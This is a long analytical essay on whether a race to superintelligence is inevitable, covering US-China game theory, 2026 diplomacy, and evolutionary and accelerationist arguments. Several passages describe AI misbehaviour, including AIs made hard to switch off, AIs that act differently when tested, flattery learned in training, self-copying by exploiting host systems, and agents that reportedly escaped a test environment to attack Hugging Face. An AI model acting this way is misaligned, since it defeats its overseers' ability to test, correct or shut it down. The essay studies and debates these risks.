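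American officials have used much of this reasoning. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". President Donald Trump wrote in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements are good evidence that American officials talk about a race, but weaker evidence that the government is running one, since the commission can only make recommendations.

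### A game with two states

A simple game shows when the argument works. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If either state builds it, there is a probability *p* that humans lose control and both states receive a payoff of −100. The other payoffs are illustrative and apply if humans keep control.

| What happens | Value if control holds | Expected value | At *p* = 1% | At *p* = 10% |
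|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state builds alone | 10 | 10 − 110*p* | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 − 102*p* | 1.0 | −8.2 |
| A state holds back while its rival builds | −5 | −5 − 95*p* | −6.0 | −14.5 |

For example, a state that builds alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 10 − 110*p*.

If the rival builds, a state does better by building too for every *p* below 100 per cent, because the danger exists either way and building at least avoids domination. If the rival holds back, building is better only when 10 − 110*p* is more than 4, which means *p* is below 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent.

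Below that threshold, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states build and end up worse off than if neither had built. At *p* = 1 per cent, each gets about 1 instead of 4.

Above the threshold, each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is building or holding back. Racing therefore remains stable, but mutual restraint is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

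Beliefs about risk decide which game the states are playing, and in a stag hunt the outcome also depends on trust. Let *q* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is the better choice when *q* is more than 7(1 − *p*)/(1 + 103*p*). If *p* is 6 per cent, the state must be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. That threshold falls to about 56 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent, and to about 26 per cent if *p* is 20 per cent.

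How much a state fears its rival also matters. If holding back while the rival builds is worth −50 instead of −5, the threshold stays at 5.5 per cent, but at *p* = 10 per cent the trust required rises from 56 to 90 per cent. Two officials could agree exactly about the danger of AI but disagree about racing because one expects much worse treatment from China.

Neither version of the game makes superintelligence inevitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, states that act separately will build it by default, but an agreement with penalties could still stop them. In the stag hunt, they might hold back even without penalties.

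The sketch leaves out several things that could change the result, including differences in what the two states believe. One overconfident government is enough to start a race. If it thinks *p* is 1 per cent and the other government thinks it is 10 per cent, the first will build whatever the second does. The second, if it knows this, will build too, despite its fears.

The sketch also leaves out verification, the means by which each state can check what the other is doing. Suppose both have agreed to hold back, and if one cheats, the other has a probability *d* of finding out early enough to start building too. At *p* = 1 per cent, cheating is worth 8.9 if it stays secret and about 1 if it doesn't, so it is worse than holding back once *d* is above 62 per cent. Good inspection can therefore make restraint stable even between governments that think the danger is small.

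Finally, the sketch assumes that a race is no more dangerous than a single project. If two hurried projects are riskier than one, a state may do better to hold back even if it knows that its rival is building. This would be true, for example, if the chance of losing control were 10 per cent when one state builds and more than about 16 per cent when both do.

### The case for racing and the replies

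Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build AGI, but they present the case for it fairly. That case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it will give a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and some other country is racing or probably will. Someone who accepts all four will see holding back as surrender. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

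Supporters of racing also have answers to the fear of losing control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could spend part of its lead on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since the leader in it is more careful when its lead is bigger. Alignment researchers may also need the most capable models to study and to use as assistants, so a slower race could slow their work too. And if AGI would cure diseases, every year of delay would leave people sick who could have been cured.

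A lead helps only if a state can keep it. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can catch up without repeating the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level keeps out a determined and well-funded state. A rival might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

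A small lead may not be decisive either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing reply that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a huge one very quickly. It could, but progress that fast also makes it more likely that humans lose control of the AI, in which case no state has the advantage.

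Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

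In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which both of these later works draw on, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. One danger they raise is preventive war. The more firmly a government believes that superintelligence brings domination, the more reason it has to race, but also to attack a rival that is about to get it. They also warn that even if a country won the race, whoever controlled the system could use it against people at home and end the country's democracy.

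The likelihood of such a war is unclear. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would readily attack a nuclear-armed state to stop seemingly harmless research, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

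Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a state that has decided not to stop. The claim that alignment research needs frontier models is true, but researchers also need time to study them. Some dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A perfectly obedient AI could help a dictator, and people could gradually hand decisions to AI because their competitors do.

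Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case by changing the payoffs in a game like the one above. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, racing together 2, and holding back alone 0. The dangers of a race lower the value of racing together to 1, but racing still beats holding back. Their doubts about a decisive advantage then lower the value of racing alone to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Finally, the benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

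Someone who is sure that AGI brings domination, and who expects little from cooperation, could accept their first change, reject the rest, and still conclude that the states face a prisoner's dilemma. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the danger only when both states race. If a state that builds alone can also lose control, as in the earlier game, a high enough risk turns the dilemma into a stag hunt even for someone who has no doubts about the prize.

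They do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They argue that no state is ever in that situation, because its own conduct affects what the rival does. By racing, it persuades the rival that racing is necessary. This is plausible for two governments watching each other closely, but the argument is weaker if the rival's companies would continue for commercial reasons whatever the United States did.

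States might also hold back out of fear instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each power threaten to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. In the game, the threat would lower the value of building alone, since a state could not expect to finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a regime might gain some time, but could also lead to nuclear war if one side wrongly believed that the other was training a forbidden model. They doubt it could last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues raise the same problem for treaties. This problem supports the view that superintelligence will arrive eventually,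 but not that it must arrive soon.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds that neither China's public statements nor the public evidence about its investment and use of resources supports the idea that it is in such a race.

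Two papers also suggest that states were not in an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries and that developers published the weights of many leading models, both of which states in such a race would probably prevent. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The papers share two authors and both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not fully independent evidence.

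Some of the people who describe AI development as a race between states also benefit from that description. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that rules on using copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. Such an interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and urged countries to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The speech is weak evidence that China isn't planning to dominate the world with a secret system. A government with that plan would have little reason to encourage sharing, but a country that is behind gains from sharing whatever its plans are.

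The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said publicly that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. NBC News reported the next month that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some in the United States had noticed.

Influential Chinese advisers also oppose slowing AI in general, but support limits on some of the systems most likely to escape control. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters more than anything. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he and other Chinese experts were responding to calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for a more cautious pace. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University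 said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

China's armed forces have also tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who was quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This gives other armies reason to worry, but speeding up decisions does not require superintelligence.

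The evidence on chips is ambiguous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. This might suggest that China is preparing for a long contest and would rather not depend on its rival, since a government in a desperate hurry would presumably buy every chip it could. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said China was probably many years behind. If he is right, China's restraint could simply reflect a shortage of computing power, but the United States could also slow down for some time without losing its lead in chips.

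There is fairly strong evidence that the Chinese state has no visible crash programme to build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone in China will try. American companies are trying without a government crash programme, and Chinese companies could do the same. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that the United States must hurry because the Chinese state is already racing, but it doesn't show that China would stop if the United States did.

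### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump refused to slow American development. After Dario Amodei called in September for pacing frontier AI development, Trump said that a smart president was all the control AI needed. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would allow nothing to "control or stifle" AI. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so its statements about SI are rarely about superintelligence in particular.

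At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord may help each company trust that its competitors are taking some care, but it has no legal force, and an auditor can't stop a company from training a more capable model.

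The United States and China also began to talk about AI. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first exchange in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue formal and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

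In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Shared testing methods could make it less likely that one overconfident government starts a race, because if both governments ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, their estimates of *p* would move closer together.

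Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without naming any limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

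The understanding could reduce the risk of accidental war, one of the dangers of a race. It does nothing to slow the race, because it covers how armies use AI, not what developers build. Bessent likewise insisted that it had nothing to do with competition.

Meanwhile, the competition was intensifying. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one that avoids slowing itself and tries to slow its rivals, and in November the United States did both. But Rendall and colleagues note that Washington had earlier loosened its chip controls repeatedly, which a government intent on winning at any cost would not have done.

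Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems. The United States may well need protection, but a Chinese official could make the same argument about American models, citing the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They had so far committed to a warning channel and an exchange of views. These commitments demanded little of either side, so keeping them would be only weak evidence that a government could be trusted to keep more demanding ones. An agreement to let foreign inspectors into the largest data centres would be much better evidence, because each government would be giving up secrets it would rather keep.

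## Evolutionary arguments

The commercial and strategic arguments explain the race to superintelligence by what managers and officials want or fear. Evolutionary arguments seem to assume less about motives. Even if most companies and governments held back, a few might not, and those few might grow until they dominated the world without anyone planning it.

People who say that evolution will bring superintelligence may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that competition favours companies and states that use AI. Another is that competition among AI systems favours selfish ones, which is a claim about how AI will behave. The third is that evolution, or even the universe, tends towards greater intelligence.

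### Selection among companies and states

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take as their starting point:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success.
- Differential success: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.

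The conditions for natural selection don't require genes, so companies can meet them too. Some companies use AI more than others, a company usually stays similar from one year to the next, and profitable companies expand while unprofitable ones close.

Suppose that heavy users of AI make up 1 per cent of an industry and grow 10 per cent a year faster than the rest. Let *p* be their share. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each year. It reaches 1 when heavy users make up half the industry, so

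1.1ᵗ = 99, and *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 years.

If heavy users doubled relative to the rest every year, they would reach half the industry in log₂ 99 years, or about 6.6.

A small difference in growth can therefore transform an industry within a century, but the change is too slow to support a prediction about the next decade. After ten years with a 10 per cent advantage, heavy users would still have only about 2.6 per cent of the industry. The advantage must also last. If a law made heavy users grow more slowly than the rest, their share would shrink.

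The calculation assumes so many companies that luck averages out, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. The Moran process, a standard model in population genetics named after the statistician Patrick Moran, shows how much this matters. It describes a population with a fixed number of members, *N*. At each step one member makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a random member. A variant with relative fitness *r* is *r* times as likely as any other member to make the copy. If the variant starts with one member, its chance of eventually taking over is (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ). With a 10 per cent advantage (*r* = 1.1), the results are:

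| Members | Chance of taking over with no advantage | Chance with a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 52% |

In a population of a thousand, the advantage makes a takeover about 90 times as likely. In a population of five, it adds four percentage points to the chance of a takeover, and in a population of two it hardly matters. With so few competitors, the outcome depends much more on luck and on what particular people decide. A very large advantage would still matter, since a variant with twice its rival's fitness would win two times in three even in a population of two.

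States fit the conditions even less well. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Conquest has destroyed many states, which is why the political scientist Allan Dafoe treats competition as a filter on what societies can choose. But two nuclear powers, such as the United States and China, can't easily eliminate each other.

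Companies and states can also copy successful rivals, which is much faster than waiting for selection to remove the unsuccessful. But copying is a decision by people who can think about its consequences. If China copies an American AI programme because it fears falling behind, the security dilemma already explains why, and an evolutionary argument adds nothing to that explanation.

Selection is a more plausible explanation for how AI spreads among the millions of ordinary businesses that might use it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes automation as an evolutionary trend in which AI does better than people because it is fitter, and predicts an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may struggle to control. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* extends the argument to competition between nations.

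But ordinary businesses can beat their rivals without superintelligence, and their demand for better models is the same commercial motive behind the economic argument. Selection also acts only on variants that already exist, and an unfinished superintelligence costs its developer money without giving it any advantage. If every model along the way earns more than it costs, competition could lead developers to superintelligence. But if one step would lose money for years, a company will take it only if its managers and investors choose to.

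### Selection among AI systems

The claim that selection favours selfish AI concerns how AI systems would behave once people had built them. Hendrycks (2023) gives the fullest argument for it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

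By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread one's own information at the expense of others. This doesn't require intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. This behavior spread because flukes that did it left more descendants.

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects AIs to vary because different users will want different ones. Developers will reuse code, data and designs, and AIs may imitate earlier ones, so there will be inheritance even without exact copying. AIs will also differ in fitness, because users will adopt some more than others.

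He gives two examples of how this could favour selfishness. In the first, one AI is easy to switch off and another is so tied into a company's operations that switching it off would be expensive. The company is more likely to keep the latter, so AIs that are hard to switch off become more common. In the second example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The AI told not to get caught has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. AI generations could also be very short, perhaps minutes, so changes that take many centuries in animals might happen quickly.

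In nature, cooperation can evolve between relatives or between partners who can repay each other. Hendrycks doubts that either route would protect people, because advanced AIs would not be our relatives and we would have little to offer them.

He also offers historical evidence. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning because systems that learn from data were more capable, even though their makers don't fully understand them. This is good evidence that competition can lead people to give up some understanding of their machines. It is much weaker evidence about selfishness, since a system can be hard to understand without acting to spread itself.

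In lecture slides with the same title as his paper, Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment inevitable given natural selection, but he doesn't use the word about superintelligence. His argument assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI, so it can't also show that they will. If he is right, they have a reason to stop. He also thinks people can "thwart Darwinian logic", and he urges companies and countries to cooperate so that competition no longer drives development.

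### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks infers too much from this. The conditions are a minimum. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs. Dogs that attack people are likely to die without offspring, so selection works against aggression.

Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's account, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical natural selection, changes are small and random, offspring inherit them with few errors from one or two parents, and no one guides the outcome. AI engineers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from competitors and, most importantly, choose which systems to develop further. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in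 the wild.

Biologists call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and feral when they escape that control. By this definition, nearly all of today's AI is domesticated, but that doesn't make it safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. That danger would come from what the breeders wanted, so it would not support Hendrycks's claim that selection produces selfishness when nobody wants it.

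Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that in each generation a selfish AI leaves 1 + *g* times as many copies as an obedient one, unless its developer notices the selfishness and deletes it, which happens with probability *d*. Selfish AIs become more common only if

(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

If selfishness brings a 10 per cent advantage, developers can stop its spread by catching just over 9 per cent of selfish AIs in each generation. If selfishness doubles the number of copies, they must catch more than half. Lewontin's conditions don't specify the size of the advantage (*g*) or the share of selfish AIs caught (*d*), so we can't use them alone to determine whether selfishness will spread.

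Hendrycks expects deception to keep *d* low. He compares AI with the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during tests. An AI that could tell when it was being tested might pass every test and then behave differently. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes what Hendrycks needs to prove, since an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. For this to count as evolution, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

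The charge of circularity is only partly right, because selection doesn't have to create the first deceptive AI. Training could do that. Hendrycks notes that people reward AIs for answers they believe are true, so training can favour an AI that tells people what they want to hear. If developers then kept the models that pleased them most, selection could spread that behaviour. Boudry and Friederich are still right that pleasing users is very different from seeking power over them.

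They also doubt that ruthless markets must produce dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and regulators investigate them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Safety standards in nuclear power also rose, although critics had predicted that competition would erode them.

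Boudry and Friederich name two ways in which AI differs from aircraft. It has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and engineers understand it less well. They answer the second point by noting that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. Another difference is who bears the harm, and this one supports Hendrycks's argument. Passengers suffer in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A company that buys an unsafe AI may profit while strangers bear most of the harm, in which case its choices as a customer will do little to make AI safer.

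In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder settings, where people choose what to copy, from ecosystem settings, where AIs copy themselves without anyone choosing. According to the abstract excerpt in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they want rules that restrict replication and make deception a disadvantage.

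In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes examples given by Müller and his co-authors. One is Tierra, a closed digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites. Müller and his co-authors think some current methods are moving in this direction, especially the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves to produce new versions. Boudry answers that people still set the coding tests that largely decide which agents have descendants. He is right about that system, but it also shows that people can leave the production of variants to AI while controlling selection themselves, and a developer in a hurry might leave both to AI.

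Müller and his co-authors disagree with Boudry about models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that when thousands of users copy and alter a model, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Some users will want a model that evades filters or keeps people hooked. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, however many there are, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same direction. This reply counts against the claim that AI in general will become selfish but, as Boudry accepts, it doesn't rule out that some harmful kinds will spread.

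In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some without explicit instructions and others by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that the copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also stress that people can judge complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss rare disasters.

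These experiments weaken the view that feral AI is science fiction, but they don't show that selection has begun. An AI copying itself once isn't enough, because selection would require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and make more copies without human help. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but the attack doesn't show that they left descendants outside that environment. A commenter on Boudry, *What Does AI Want?*, therefore goes too far in calling the attack proof that the line between domesticated and feral has collapsed.

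Boudry goes too far in the other direction when he writes that deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future propagation. If a model flatters its users and they prefer it, its developer may well train the next one with the same data and methods.

Boudry thinks it plausible that AI will go feral at some point, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. It would then be hard to eliminate, because imperfect attempts would leave the copies best at escaping, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and an AI that could run its own power stations might not need people. Boudry mentions that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, and he relies on obedient AIs to protect us from feral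 ones.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurements that regulators could use to determine when a system has become able to evolve. Such measurements would help settle the dispute, since both sides want to keep AI from reproducing in the wild and disagree mainly about how close it is to doing so.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Some people welcome the prospect of machines replacing humans as the next step in evolution. Hendrycks quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" but found this acceptable because the universe is moving towards higher complexity. As early as 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

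Natural selection gives little support to the idea that evolution tends towards greater intelligence. It favours whatever leaves the most descendants in a particular place, and the benefits of intelligence only sometimes outweigh its drawbacks. Bacteria thrive without brains, and many parasites have lost organs that their ancestors had. The most complex organisms may become more complex over time simply because life began with simple ones, so this trend doesn't show that evolution has a goal.

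The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the best-known argument that progress follows a law. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that he accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it nears its limits, which makes an S-curve. Another technology then takes over and goes further, as when computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors, and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that these S-curves join into one exponential curve, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns.

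Suppose that a new technology arrives every ten years, with a limit ten times as high as the last one's. Each technology levels off, but the best performance available grows tenfold per decade, or about 26 per cent a year. This exponential growth depends on better technologies arriving regularly. If the next ones took 20 and then 30 years to arrive, growth would fall to about 12 and then 8 per cent a year. If none arrived, growth would stop, as it has for the speed of airliners, which fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

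Kurzweil therefore needs a reason why successors will keep arriving. He can point out that better tools help people invent better tools. But later inventions may also be harder to find, and we can't tell from the past curve which effect will be stronger.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows S-curves, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of one. Kurzweil's series of S-curves might then be the lower half of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil had drawn on a list of evolutionary milestones that Modis had compiled, and Modis thought they fitted an S-curve with its steepest point near the present.

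An S-curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential in its early stages. The usual formula for its height is *L*/(1 + e⁻ᵏᵗ), where *L* is the limit, and its early part closely follows the exponential *L*eᵏᵗ. The percentage by which the S-curve falls below this exponential equals the percentage of the limit it has reached. At 10 per cent of the limit, for example, it is 10 per cent below the exponential. A forecaster with noisy data could easily miss a gap of that size while most of the growth was still to come.

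This is as much a problem for Modis as for Kurzweil, because early data also can't show where the limit is. Both also chose their milestones by judgement, and people remember more events from recent centuries than from distant ages, which makes change seem to speed up. The enormous advances in AI since 2006 don't support the idea that progress in general was about to slow, although Modis was forecasting change as a whole, not AI.

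Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extends his law far beyond computers, tracing it from the Big Bang through the first chemical structures, life, brains and human technology. He expects humans and AI to merge in the mid-2040s, and intelligence eventually to fill the universe. He calls this event, his version of the Singularity, our "destiny". Critics have called this religion. A plainer objection is that transistor prices and the formation of molecules have different causes, so a trend in the first can't confirm that a trend in the second will continue. Karl Popper's distinction between laws and trends applies here, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

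The date predicted by an earlier law of acceleration has already passed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that the world's use of coal was growing exponentially, and he generalised from this to technology and later even to thought. Fisher and Severini report that he predicted progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had put the doubling time for coal at about ten years. At that rate, the world would have produced about 4,000 times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900, but production rose roughly tenfold.

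What AI could do by 2025 doesn't show that Adams was nearly right, because he had no theory of computers and the trend he started from had failed decades earlier. He got the date from a curve that no real quantity could follow. If one doubling takes ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, so something must interrupt the pattern before then. A steady exponential doesn't have this problem, but it also doesn't give a date for a Singularity.

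Fisher and Severini call people who think such a transformation is certain "strong transformationalists", and those who think it is only likely "weak" ones. The weak view is much easier to defend. Computing has improved for a long time through several changes of technology, which is a reason to expect further improvement. But even if the trend is likely to continue, that doesn't settle what would happen if people decided to interfere with it. Fisher and Severini add that belief in the transformation creates pressure to get there first, so the trend may continue partly because people are confident that it will.

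### Accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, want AI to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, bases it on thermodynamics. He argues that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture useful energy and turn it into heat, and that life does this well but civilisations do it better. He and his co-author therefore urge people to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilisations.

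This argument draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who found in 2013 a lower limit on the heat that anything must release when it copies itself. If something makes copies at rate *g*, and the copies fall back into raw material at rate *δ*, then

*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*),

where *q* is the heat released per copy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature, and Δ*s* is the change in the copier's own entropy (a measure of disorder), in units of *k*. The more readily something multiplies than falls apart, the higher the limit on the left must be. But this is a minimum cost. It doesn't follow that whatever releases more heat will multiply, or that it will become intelligent. A forest fire releases plenty of heat.

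England has also proposed that matter driven by an outside energy source can sometimes adapt to absorb and release energy better. This hypothesis concerns particular physical systems and gives little basis for predicting what AI companies will do.

The second law of thermodynamics, which holds that total entropy doesn't decrease, can't show that superintelligence is inevitable either. The law would hold whether people built superintelligence, banned it or died out. The Earth also radiates nearly all the sunlight it absorbs back into space as heat, whether that light falls on a data centre, a forest or bare rock, so thermodynamics gives no reason to expect the data centre.

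Another version of accelerationism relies on economics. The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in the 1990s of a "technocapital singularity". In his view, markets pay for better machines, better machines expand markets, and people gradually lose control of this loop. He treats capitalism and artificial intelligence as almost a single process that depends on people only for a while. The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" for his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he expects the machine to make people richer and freer.

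The feedback loop between AI earnings and investment is real, but it can also shrink. If every dollar AI earns leads to investment that earns another $1.20, the process keeps growing. If the investment earns only 80 cents, each round is smaller than the last, and the first dollar leads to a total of only $5. The return depends on what customers will pay, what chips cost and what the law allows. Land's theory doesn't include an estimate of this return, so it can't show that nothing will stop the process.

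Even if the universe tended towards greater intelligence, that would not be a reason to help bring it about. Bodies tend to age, but nobody thinks doctors should therefore speed up ageing. Hendrycks gives an example from evolution, which left people with an appetite for sugar and fat that makes many of them ill when food is plentiful.

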